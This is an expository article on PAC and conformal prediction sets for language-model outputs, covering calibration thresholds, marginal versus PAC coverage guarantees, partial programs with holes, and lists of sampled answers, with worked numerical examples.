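# PAC prediction sets for language-model outputs: coverage guarantees by removing uncertain parts

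## What a prediction set is and what it promises

A prediction set is a set of possible outputs that a system returns in place of a single one, and it is meant to contain the correct output with a probability that the user chooses in advance. S. S. Wilks published on tolerance limits, a forerunner of prediction sets, in 1941. From 1999, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, the family of methods to which most of today's prediction sets belong. For a long time, prediction sets were mostly used for simple outputs, such as a number or one category from a list. Language models produce programs, database queries and long texts, so researchers have had to find another form of prediction set, which is the model's own output with its uncertain parts removed.

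*PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) includes a query that a language model generated for a database of stadiums and concerts. The query looks up the stadium with the most concerts after a certain year. The model wrote the condition `t2.year > 2013`, but the reference query, which the researchers treat as correct, has 2014. The model's query therefore wrongly counts concerts from 2014 and may return the wrong stadium. But it is valid SQL (the standard language for querying databases), and it runs and returns one stadium with its capacity, just as the correct query would, so nothing in the output marks 2013 as the doubtful part.

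Other mistakes are easier to spot. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) reports that syntax errors and wrong table or column names stop a query from running, and that a wrong condition often filters out all the data, leaving a suspiciously empty result. This happens in a case from *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026), where the query filters on "clip" but the database has "Clip". Other wrong conditions still return data, such as a year that is off by one. In a user study described in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), participants had to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten who worked with a language model submitted a filter that also matched the surname Adams, and got 39 instead of 21.

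Asking a second model to check the query helps only partly. On *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark with 999 faulty queries, the language models of the time caught between 34 and 49 per cent of the wrong values. Finding the faulty clause takes some work even with the correct result, which a user does not have. *EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) finds the clause during training by executing the query one clause at a time and checking whether the change each clause makes is of the same type as the difference between the final result and the correct one.

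### A set in place of an answer

The method is easiest to follow on photographs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a classifier that sorts images into a fixed list of categories, the fox squirrel among them. For each image the classifier gives every category a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Such a number can serve as a score, meaning a measure of how well a candidate output fits the input. (Angelopoulos and Bates turn the scale round, so that a high score means a bad fit; here a high score means a good one.)

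Suppose a classifier gives a blurred photograph a score of 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.30 for marmot and 0.08 for weasel, and spreads the remaining 0.07 thinly over all other categories. The prediction set contains every category that scores at least some threshold τ. When τ is 0.2, the set contains fox squirrel and marmot, and lowering τ to 0.05 adds weasel. Lowering τ can add categories but never removes any.

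The scores alone don't determine where to set τ, because a score of 0.55 need not mean that the classifier is right 55 per cent of the time. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* that deep networks typically overfit their training data, so their scores overstate how reliable they are. The user therefore sets τ with a calibration set of, say, 500 photographs that were not used in training and whose correct categories are known. For each photograph, the user records the score the classifier gave to the correct category, and then sorts the 500 scores. If the user accepts an error level ε of 10 per cent, τ is the 50th lowest score. Barring ties, the prediction set then omits the correct category for 49 of the calibration photographs and includes it for the other 451.

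The coverage of a prediction set is the probability that it contains the correct output. High coverage is easy to achieve if size does not matter. A procedure that returns the complete list of categories nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, has 90 per cent coverage and is useless. Angelopoulos and Bates note that calibration yields sets with the right coverage even when the scores are random noise, but each set is then a random sample of the categories, large enough to contain the correct one at the required rate. Although the guarantee holds whatever the quality of the model, the usefulness of the sets depends on that quality almost entirely. With a decent model, the size of a set is informative. When Park and colleagues built sets for an image classifier at an error level of 1 per cent, using 20,000 calibration images, the sets were substantially larger for the images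 the classifier got wrong.

### Two guarantees

Calibration fixes what happens on the 500 photographs. The user cares about the next one, and there are two guarantees about it, which differ in what the probability ranges over. Write Z for the calibration set, (x, y) for a new input with its correct output, and C_Z(x) for the prediction set that the system returns for x after calibration on Z. The marginal guarantee is

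$$\Pr_{Z,\,(x,y)}\big[\,y \in C_Z(x)\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon$$

Here the probability is over both the calibration set and the new example. If we ran many trials, each time drawing 500 new calibration photographs, computing a new threshold and classifying one new photograph, the set would contain the correct category in at least 90 per cent of the trials on average.

In practice, almost everyone calibrates a classifier once and keeps the threshold. The coverage of that classifier is then a fixed number that depends on which calibration examples were drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate how much this coverage varies. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90 per cent, it typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent. Because the values scatter around the target, close to half of all calibration sets produce a classifier whose true coverage is below 90 per cent.

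The marginal guarantee by itself allows coverage to vary between data sets by far more than a couple of percentage points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows this with a deliberately contrived example of full conformal prediction, which recomputes all the scores for each new input instead of keeping a separate calibration set. At an error level of 10 per cent and with plenty of data, roughly one data set in ten gives a system whose prediction sets always miss the correct answer. The marginal guarantee still holds because the average coverage over data sets is 90 per cent. Coverage varies much less for methods with a separate calibration set, provided that the examples are independent. Its standard deviation is then about three percentage points with 100 calibration examples and about one with 1,000.

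The PAC guarantee pulls the two sources of chance apart:

$$\Pr_{Z}\Big[\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \in C_Z(x)\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon\;\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over new examples only, with the calibration set and hence the threshold held fixed, so it is the true coverage of one particular system. The outer probability is over calibration sets. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. "Approximately correct" refers to the tolerated error level ε, and "probably" refers to the failure probability δ, the chance that a calibration set yields a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds ε. If ε is 10 per cent, δ is 1 per cent, and a hundred teams each calibrate the same model on their own data, then on average at least 99 of them will end up with a system that has 90 per cent coverage or more. A team whose system has lower coverage cannot tell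 this from its calibration data.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018; conference version 2012) states this two-parameter guarantee for conformal methods and connects it with the older theory of tolerance regions. The extra assurance requires a slightly lower τ than the marginal guarantee does, and therefore larger sets. τ must be low enough to leave fewer than 49 errors on the 500 calibration photographs.

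*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) recommends the PAC guarantee when the coverage level has to hold across all of a system's predictions. Suppose a company calibrates a query assistant once, on 500 queries, and then uses it to answer 100,000. If the calibration draw was unlucky and the true miss rate is 13 per cent, about 13,000 users get a set without the correct query, instead of the 10,000 the company had planned for, and answering more queries does not lower that rate. The marginal guarantee is enough for someone who recalibrates before every prediction, or who only cares about the average over many separately calibrated systems.

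Both guarantees are about coverage averaged over inputs, not coverage for any particular query. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that methods with a separate calibration set can guarantee coverage given the calibration data, but no method can guarantee it for each individual input without further assumptions.

### Where the examples have to come from

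The PAC guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. For a query assistant, this means that the mix of users, databases and kinds of question stays the same after calibration, and that no example depends on another. This assumption is harder to meet in real use, most obviously when people start to ask different things.

The marginal guarantee needs less. It is enough that the examples are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, but the reverse is not true. Take a pool of 501 queries, shuffle them, calibrate on the first 500 and treat the last as new. These examples are not independent, since every query that comes up changes what is left in the pool. They are exchangeable, though, and the marginal guarantee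 follows by counting. Rank all 501 queries by the score that the model gives to the correct answer. The last query is equally likely to take any of the 501 places. With τ at the 50th lowest of the calibration scores, the set misses only if the last query takes one of the 50 lowest places, and the probability of that is 50/501, just under 10 per cent. (This is also the reason for choosing the 50th number and not the 51st, which would give 51/501, just over.)

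The same pool shows why exchangeability is too weak for the PAC guarantee. After the 500 calibration queries are drawn, only one query remains, so coverage on the remainder is 100 per cent if the set contains that query's correct answer and zero if it does not. It is zero about one time in ten, however large the pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the guarantee requires the distribution of calibration scores to converge to the true distribution as their number grows, which independence ensures but exchangeability does not.

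### Tokens and trees

Applying this to queries instead of photographs requires scores for text. A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. In the concert query, the model might have been nearly certain of the keyword `WHERE`, then put 0.5 on 2013 and 0.4 on 2014 (again invented figures), so token probabilities can hint at where an error is. The probability of the whole output is less informative because it falls with length. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each give a product of 0.37. Researchers usually add the negative logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The ranking stays the same, except that lower totals now mean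 more probable outputs, and one can see how much each part of the output adds to the total improbability.

Single tokens make poor units for marking doubt, because half a name or a lone bracket means nothing by itself. Programs come with better units. A syntax tree represents a program as a hierarchy of the parts it consists of, such as clauses, expressions and names, and leaves out mere punctuation. Khakhar and colleagues use the one-line Python program `print([1,2,3])` as an example. In slightly simplified form, its tree has six nodes:

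```
function call:  print([1,2,3])
├── name:  print
└── list:  [1,2,3]
    ├── number:  1
    ├── number:  2
    └── number:  3
```

Each node corresponds to an unbroken stretch of the program text, which lies inside the stretch of the node above it. A subtree is a node and everything below it. Removing the subtree of the list removes both of its brackets, so the remaining text is still readable. In an SQL query, the large branches are clauses such as `SELECT`, `FROM` and `WHERE`, and the year 2013 is a leaf at the end of the `WHERE` branch. Obtaining the tree takes no extra work, because a computer has to build one anyway before it can compile or interpret a program.

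### Too many outputs to list

In principle, the method for photographs works unchanged for queries. We could score every possible query by its probability and keep those that reach τ, and both guarantees would hold. The problem is that there are too many possible queries. If only ten tokens are plausible at each of 20 positions, which is modest for a query, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A prediction set with one in a billion of them would still contain a hundred billion queries, and each further position multiplies that number by ten. Khakhar and colleagues point out that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length, so a set that holds only a small fraction of them can still be exponentially large. No one can read such a set, and Zhang and colleagues see the same problem wherever outputs have a complex structure.

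A prediction set can also be described without listing its members. For the concert query, the method of Khakhar and colleagues returns a single query with two holes, one for the column the query groups by and the other in the condition, which now reads `t2.year > ??`. The set contains every query that filling the holes can produce, including the reference query with 2014.

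## From calibration errors to a guarantee

The number of holes in the concert query depends on the threshold τ, which depends on a count of errors. Khakhar and colleagues took this count unchanged from Park and colleagues, who devised it for neural networks that classify images, track objects in video and predict the motion of a simulated robot. The method uses only scores, so the same mathematics applies to SQL queries and to photographs of animals, which are again the easier case to follow.

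### Counting misses

Let f(x, y) be the score the model gives output y for input x. The prediction set misses an example when the correct output scores below the threshold τ. Let M(τ) be the number of misses on the n calibration examples. The user sets a limit k on this number and takes the highest, and so most selective, τ for which M(τ) is at most k. This τ is the (k+1)-th lowest calibration score of a correct output.

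That leaves the choice of k. Park and colleagues use

$$k(\varepsilon,\delta,n)=\max\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}<\delta\Big\}$$

The sum is the probability that a Binomial(n, ε) variable is at most k, which is the probability of k or fewer misses in n independent trials when each trial is a miss with probability ε. A system whose true miss rate is exactly ε, the highest rate the user accepts, may by luck show k or fewer misses on the calibration examples. The formula gives the largest k for which the probability of this is below δ. A computer finds k by adding up the terms, starting from i = 0, and stopping at the last term that keeps the sum below δ.

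### Why the guarantee holds

The user chooses the threshold, written τ̂, so as to get k misses. Barring ties, M is therefore exactly k at τ̂ for every possible calibration set, good or bad. Since M is not a binomial variable at this threshold, we can't argue directly that a system with only k misses is unlikely to be a bad one. The proof instead compares τ̂ with another threshold that does not depend on the calibration data.

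1. Let τ* be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly ε. No one knows its value, but the model and the distribution of inputs determine it before anyone draws a calibration set.
2. Suppose calibration has gone wrong, so that the true miss rate at τ̂ exceeds ε. Raising a threshold can only take outputs out of the sets, so the true miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. Therefore τ̂ must be higher than τ*.
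3. The sets at τ̂ then lie inside the sets at τ*, and they miss every calibration example that the sets at τ* miss. Hence M(τ*) ≤ M(τ̂) ≤ k.
4. Because τ* is fixed and the examples are independent, M(τ*) really is a Binomial(n, ε) variable. The probability that it is k or less is below δ, by the choice of k.

Calibration can therefore go wrong only when an event of probability below δ occurs, and this is the PAC guarantee.

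Steps 2 and 3 both rely on nested sets, meaning sets ordered by the threshold so that each contains the next. Step 2 uses nesting on the whole population of inputs to conclude that a bad threshold must lie above τ*. Step 3 uses it on the calibration examples to carry the count over from the threshold the user chose to the one fixed beforehand. Without nesting, a user who tries many thresholds may pick one that passes by chance. Suppose there are 50 candidates, all with a true miss rate of 10 per cent or slightly more, and each has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing the count. If their errors were independent, at least one would pass about a third of the time. For sets that are not nested, Zhang and colleagues test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance.

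Step 1 assumes that some threshold has a miss rate of exactly ε. Such a threshold exists if no single score value has positive probability, which Park and colleagues assume. When many examples share a score, the miss rate can jump from below ε to above it. Vovk's proof also covers this case. It takes the threshold at which the jump occurs and uses the fact that k or fewer misses become less probable as the chance of a miss on each example rises.

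### A hundred photographs

With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, a system whose true miss rate is exactly ε has 10 misses on average. The probability is 0.8 per cent that it has 3 or fewer misses, 2.4 per cent that it has 4 or fewer, and 5.8 per cent that it has 5 or fewer. The PAC rule therefore allows at most 4 misses at δ = 0.05 and at most 3 at δ = 0.01.

Split conformal prediction, the standard procedure for the marginal guarantee, splits the data into a part for training and a part for calibration. It allows ⌊ε(n+1)⌋ − 1 misses, where the brackets mean rounding down, which gives 9 here. The probability of 9 or fewer misses is 45 per cent, so a team that calibrates this way has a 45 per cent chance of ending up with a system that misses more than one input in ten.

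Suppose the ten lowest scores for the correct category among the 100 calibration photographs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31. The marginal rule takes the tenth as τ, the PAC rule at δ = 0.05 takes the fifth, and at δ = 0.01 it takes the fourth. For the blurred photograph, which scored 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.30 for marmot and 0.08 for weasel, the results are:

| Rule | Misses allowed | τ | Prediction set |
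|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 9 | 0.31 | fox squirrel |
| PAC, δ = 0.05 | 4 | 0.09 | fox squirrel, marmot |
| PAC, δ = 0.01 | 3 | 0.07 | fox squirrel, marmot, weasel |

The model, the photograph and the error level are the same in all three rows. We include the extra animals so that we can know this particular calibration is probably a good one.

The two rules differ only in where they cut the sorted list, and Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows how to convert each into the other. The marginal rule for a 10 per cent error level allows 9 misses in 100, which also gives a PAC guarantee at δ = 0.05, but for an error level of about 15.2 per cent. Someone whose software offers only the marginal rule can set its error level to 4 per cent. It will then allow 3 misses in 100, the same number as the PAC rule for 10 per cent at δ =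 0.01.

### How many examples it takes

The strictest possible limit is k = 0, with τ at the lowest score. Even this limit fails if there are too few examples, because a system with a true miss rate of 10 per cent has no misses in n examples with probability 0.9ⁿ. For δ = 0.01, this probability must be below 1 per cent. It is 1.08 per cent with 43 examples and 0.97 per cent with 44. With fewer than 44 calibration examples, the method can therefore certify only the trivial set of all possible outputs at these settings, which for a query would be a single hole and no text. The marginal rule can produce a nontrivial set with only 9 examples.

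Calibrating with the minimum number of examples is unwise because k is then 0, so the sets must include the correct output for every calibration example. A single example on which the model is badly wrong will lower τ for all future inputs.

Lowering the error level ε sharply increases the minimum number of examples. At δ = 0.01, the minimum is 44 for an error level of 10 per cent, 90 for 5 per cent and 459 for 1 per cent. Lowering the failure probability δ has a much smaller effect, since the minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. At an error level of 10 per cent, going from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.00001 raises it from 44 to 110. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in the sizes of their sets, which changed far more with ε than with δ.

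These numbers are low because the rule uses the binomial probabilities themselves and not an approximation to them. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, in which the marginal rule at error level ε′ yields the PAC guarantee at any level

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \varepsilon'+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The Hoeffding bound is convenient for rough estimates, but for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 it needs more than 230 examples before it allows a positive ε′. General-purpose bounds from learning theory need far more. Park and colleagues tried one based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, it gave no guarantee with their 20,000 calibration images. By their formulas, it would have needed about 271,000, while the binomial count needs 1,146.

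### Why coverage comes out above the target

Because the rule allows fewer misses than the error level suggests, coverage is usually higher than the user asked for. If no scores tie, the average coverage over many calibration sets is 1 − (k+1)/(n+1), by the same ranking argument as for the marginal guarantee. For an error level of 10 per cent and δ = 0.01 this gives:

| Calibration examples | Misses allowed, marginal rule | Misses allowed, PAC rule | Average coverage, PAC rule |
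|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 3 | 0 | 97.8% |
| 100 | 9 | 3 | 96.0% |
| 500 | 49 | 34 | 93.0% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 78 | 92.1% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 930 | 90.7% |

The gap between average coverage and the 90 per cent target is a safety margin against an unlucky calibration set. Larger calibration sets vary less, so they need a smaller margin. The margin is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

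Some of the slack arises because misses come in whole numbers, so the rule can rarely use up δ exactly. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, allowing 4 misses gives an actual failure probability of 2.4 per cent, less than half of δ, but allowing a fifth would raise it above δ. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes the same effect in an older statistical method and notes that it is strongest for small and moderate samples.

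Measured miss rates stayed within ε in all but one case. On a small data set of heart arrhythmias, with 90 calibration examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule allows 4 misses, or 4.4 per cent. Park and colleagues measured a miss rate of 4.35 per cent on test data. With 20,000 calibration images, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the rule allows 142 misses, or 0.71 per cent. Two image classifiers had measured miss rates of 0.66 and 0.61 per cent. The exception was one of two small regression data sets, with at most 100 calibration examples, where the sets missed 12.5 per cent of the time, above the permitted 10 per cent. Park and colleagues attribute this to the fairly large δ of 0.05. That is possible, but a miss rate measured on a small test set is uncertain, so the true rate may have been within the limit.

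For database queries and Python programs, Khakhar and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and found coverage above the target at every error level they tried. They attribute the gap to an allowance for sampling error, which would shrink with more calibration examples. Their method also considers only thresholds spaced 0.01 apart. Several calibration examples can become misses between one threshold and the next, so the best available threshold may have fewer than k misses, which widens the gap slightly.

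### From tolerance limits to conformal prediction

The calculation with 0.9ⁿ goes back to 1941, when Wilks asked how large a sample must be for its extremes to enclose a desired share of a population with a given probability, assuming only that the population is continuous. If the largest of n measurements is used as an upper limit, the chance that at least a share γ of the population lies below it is 1 − γⁿ for any such population. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) uses this formula to bound contamination levels from a limited number of measurements. With γ = 0.9 and a required probability of 99 per cent, the formula gives a minimum of 44 measurements, as above.

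Engineers use the method when each observation is costly. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* applies it to computer simulations whose output has an unknown distribution. After 100 runs, there is a 95 per cent probability that the range from the smallest to the largest output contains more than 95.3 per cent of the distribution. Wilks's limits can also be set further in, for example at the second or tenth largest value, and the sum of binomial terms then replaces γⁿ.

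According to Hulsman, Wald extended the theory to several variables at once in 1943, and Tukey extended it to regions of any shape in 1947. These tolerance limits describe a population of measurements, whereas a prediction set has to depend on the input. Vovk's 2012 paper connected the two. Once the model is trained and fixed, each calibration example has one score, that of its correct output, and these scores are a sample from the kind of population Wilks studied. A lower tolerance limit for the scores is a threshold τ, and the prediction set contains every output that scores at least τ. Vovk calls the resulting property training-conditional validity, which is the same as the PAC guarantee.

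Vovk also tested the marginal rule, which does not use the stricter count, on spam detection. With 999 calibration messages and an error level of 5 per cent, the measured miss rates ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent over eight random splits of the data. Part of this spread comes from the test sets, which had only 1,000 messages each.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to Vovk's. They contributed an explicit algorithm for computing k and τ, and a way of preparing the scores of deep networks that makes the sets smaller.

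### What the model's accuracy changes

The proof requires f to be fixed before calibration, but f need not be an accurate probability, or even a probability. To keep f fixed, Park and colleagues use three separate datasets: one to train the network, one to adjust its probabilities, and a calibration set to choose τ. If the network were also trained on the calibration examples, it would score their correct outputs too highly, and τ would be too high for new inputs.

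The adjustment in the middle, called temperature scaling, uses a single number fitted to data to make overconfident probabilities less extreme. It keeps the order of the categories for each photograph but changes how scores compare between photographs, which matters because τ is the same for all of them. Suppose a model gives three categories 1/3 each for one photograph, and 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for another. Any τ low enough to admit the second category for the second photograph also admits all three categories for the first photograph. If scaling moves the second photograph's scores close to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while the first photograph's stay at 1/3, a threshold of 0.4 admits two categories for the second photograph and none for the first.

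Such changes do not always help. Temperature scaling made the sets smaller for the image classifier AlexNet and larger for another, GoogLeNet, though the guarantee held in both cases. The accuracy of the underlying model had a clearer effect on set size. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a third classifier, ResNet, misclassified 48, 29 and 21 per cent of test images respectively, and their prediction sets became smaller in the same order.

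Taking the probabilities at face value is riskier. Park and colleagues also built sets without calibrating the threshold, adding categories in decreasing order of probability until the total reached 99 per cent. These sets did not always reach the required coverage. For ResNet with temperature scaling, they came close to it but were much larger than the sets from the binomial count.

The same freedom matters for programs, where good scores are harder to obtain. Khakhar and colleagues score a syntax tree as if each part depended only on the parts above it, although the language model uses all earlier tokens. This mismatch may put holes in the wrong places and make the sets larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

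## Prediction sets as lists of sampled answers

A simpler way to build a prediction set is to ask the model the same question several times and return the answers as a list. Repeated runs give different answers because a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. This method needs no syntax tree, works for any kind of text, and can produce a list short enough to read.

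Coverage here means that at least one item on the list is correct. Calibration therefore requires a correctness label for every sampled output. The label usually comes from running tests for programs and from comparing the output with the reference answer for trivia questions.

How long does the list have to be? If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then k samples all fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ. To keep this at or below ε, we need

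$$k=\left\lceil \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

samples. For an error level of 10 per cent, that is 4 samples when p is 0.5, 11 when p is 0.2, and 45 when p is 0.05. In practice p differs from question to question, and no one knows it for a new question.

### A stopping rule with three thresholds

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, let the length of the list depend on the answers that come up. Their procedure repeats three steps:

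1. Sample an output from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low, or if its wording overlaps too much with an output already on the list. The quality score is the output's probability, adjusted for length.
3. Otherwise add it to the list and compute a confidence score for the whole list. Stop once this score is high enough, or after 20 samples in any case.

The confidence score can be the number of samples so far, the best quality score on the list, or the sum of the quality scores. In one of the paper's examples, a model generates reports on a chest X-ray. The first two mention findings that the image does not show, and the third is correct, so the ideal procedure stops after three samples.

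Calibration has to set the thresholds for quality, overlap and confidence together. The resulting sets are not nested, because a strict quality threshold with a late stop may cover inputs that a lenient threshold with an early stop misses, and vice versa. The proof for a single threshold therefore no longer applies. Quach and colleagues instead test each combination of thresholds separately, comparing its number of misses on the calibration set with the same binomial limit as before.

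To keep bad combinations from passing by luck, the researchers use one part of the calibration data to find and order promising ones, then test them in that order on the rest. From those that pass, they choose the one that best balances short lists and few wasted samples. The result has a PAC guarantee. If no combination passes, the system returns no list for any input.

Quach and colleagues tested this method on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with δ at 0.05, and the average miss rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, confidence scores based on the model's probabilities gave lists less than half as long as simple counting did. On the longer texts, counting gave lists of competitive length. *Conformal Language Modeling* has no experiments on code, but *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) adapts the method to a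 formal language.

### Calibrating the number of samples

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) present Generative Prediction Sets, a method that calibrates only the number of samples. For each calibration problem, they draw up to 25 samples and record the position K of the first correct one, or 26 if there is none. A list of the first k samples covers the problem exactly when K is at most k. These lists are nested, so K can be used in the same way as the score of the correct output for photographs.

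Calibrating K directly would give every problem the same number of samples. To give hard problems more, the researchers use separate problems to train a small neural network that estimates p, the chance that a single sample is correct, from a language model's internal state after the model reads the prompt. The formula above turns this estimate into a provisional number of samples. The researchers measure how far K exceeds the provisional number on each calibration problem, and use a high quantile of these shortfalls as a correction for all new problems.

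Suppose the correction is 2 and ε is 10 per cent. A problem with an estimated p of 0.5 gets 4 + 2 = 6 samples, and one with an estimated p of 0.2 gets 13. A problem with an estimated p of 0.05 would need 47, which is over the limit of 25, so the system abstains. Formally, abstaining means returning the set of all possible outputs, so it counts as coverage.

This procedure has a marginal guarantee. To compare it with *Conformal Language Modeling*, Shahrokhi and colleagues lowered its marginal error level until it also had a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05. On a benchmark with 113 calibration problems, they had to set the marginal error level to 5.3 per cent to get a PAC error level of 10 per cent.

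They tested both methods with GPT-4o mini on competition mathematics (MATH), school arithmetic (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and data-science code (DS-1000). The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method abstained. CLM is *Conformal Language Modeling*, and its entries are ranges where its four variants differed. GPS is the version of Generative Prediction Sets described above.

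| Benchmark | CLM, ε = 10% | GPS, ε = 10% | CLM, ε = 20% | GPS, ε = 20% | CLM, ε = 25% | GPS, ε = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 100 | 29 | 90–92 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 76 | 82–91 | 4 | 16–32 | 0 |
| MBPP | 100 | 100 | 94–96 | 99 | 48–62 | 27 |
| DS-1000 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 56 | 100 | 50 |

CLM abstains on every problem if calibration finds no valid thresholds, and on none otherwise. Its 90 per cent abstention rate on MATH therefore means that calibration failed in 90 of 100 random splits of the data. GPS decides whether to abstain on each problem separately, so it still returns lists at error levels where CLM returns nothing.

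GPS did worst on MBPP. Shahrokhi and colleagues suggest that 150 training problems were too few to estimate p well. Repeated sampling also produced little variety, with about five samples containing only 1.4 different programs on average at ε = 25 per cent.

Because abstentions count as covered, the share of lists without a correct answer can exceed ε. On DS-1000 at ε = 20 per cent, coverage was 86 per cent and the system abstained on 56 per cent of the problems. Out of every 100 problems, 44 got a list and 30 of those lists contained a correct program. That is about 68 per cent of the lists, although nominal coverage is 80 per cent. On MATH at ε = 10 per cent, 71 out of every 100 problems got a list, and 64 of those lists, or 90 per cent, contained a correct answer.

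### The sampling ceiling

In 25 samples, GPT-4o mini produced a correct answer to about 85 per cent of the MATH problems. On the other 15 per cent, any list drawn from those samples misses the correct answer, whatever the thresholds. To reduce the miss rate to 10 per cent, a system would have to abstain on at least 5 per cent of the problems, even if it identified those without a correct sample perfectly. GPS abstained on 29 per cent, partly because its estimates of p are imperfect and partly because the PAC guarantee needs a safety margin.

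Drawing more samples raises the maximum achievable coverage, but with diminishing returns. Suppose p is 0.5 for half of all questions, 0.1 for another 40 per cent, and zero for the remaining 10 per cent. All five samples then fail on 35 per cent of the questions, and all 20 samples fail on 15 per cent. With 100 samples the failure rate is 10 per cent, and it can't go any lower because more samples don't help when p = 0.

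The ceiling also depends on how correctness is defined. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to trivia questions from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference reached a cutoff. With the strictest cutoff, 13.5 per cent of the questions had no correct answer among 5 samples, and 7.6 per cent had none among 20. With the most lenient cutoff, the figures were 1.1 and 0.4 per cent.

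A partial program avoids this ceiling because a hole covers text the model never wrote. If the model gave the year 2014 a probability of one in a thousand, 20 samples of the concert query would have a 98 per cent chance of missing it, but the condition `t2.year > ??` would still cover it.

### Measuring the ceiling before calibrating

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, first determine which error levels are achievable. They draw K samples for each of n calibration questions, count the questions with no correct sample, and divide this count by n + 1 to get the minimum risk level. If the user's ε is at least this level, they choose a confidence threshold by the marginal rule and return every sampled answer that reaches it.

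Their formula gives a minimum risk level that is slightly too low. The marginal rule requires the number of misses plus one, divided by n + 1, to be at most ε. If 12 of 100 calibration questions have no correct sample, the formula gives 12/101, or 11.9 per cent, but no threshold satisfies the rule when ε is below 13/101, or 12.9 per cent. With the 2,000 calibration questions that Li and colleagues used for each benchmark, the difference is only 0.05 percentage points. Hu and colleagues add the one and prove that the resulting number, averaged over calibration sets, is at least as high as the true failure rate.

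Li and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, sampling 20 answers per question. Coverage typically fell short of the target when ε was below the minimum risk level, and stayed close to the target or exceeded it when ε was above that level. The samples contained a correct answer more often than the model's single most likely output was correct, and the gap widened when the researchers labeled correctness more strictly.

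The number of samples can also be calibrated with the binomial count. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) look for the smallest number of samples whose miss rate is below a chosen level with probability 1−δ. If the largest number they allow is not enough, the system abstains. Otherwise, it filters out unreliable answers in a second step, which has its own error level. With both levels at 5 per cent, the combined limit is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent.

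Wang and colleagues state a PAC guarantee for this combined limit, but they calibrate the filter by the marginal rule, under which many calibration sets give a miss rate above the target. In their tests on trivia questions, the average miss rate for each of five models was between 7.7 and 8.9 per cent. The rate varied by more than a percentage point between runs, so some runs probably exceeded 9.75 per cent, although some of that variation comes from the test questions.

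### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

Even when ε is below the ceiling's failure rate, a system can reach its target by abstaining on the right questions. To do this, it has to guess which questions still lack a correct answer among the samples. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) bases this guess on the missing mass, the total probability of all answers that have not yet been sampled.

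They estimate it by a classical method, the Good–Turing estimator: the number of answers that have come up exactly once, divided by the number of samples. Suppose ten samples for an arithmetic problem give 42 six times, 48 twice, and 40 and 36 once each. Two answers have come up once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20 per cent. If all ten samples had been 42, the estimate would be zero. (For answers in prose, a language model first groups those that mean the same.)

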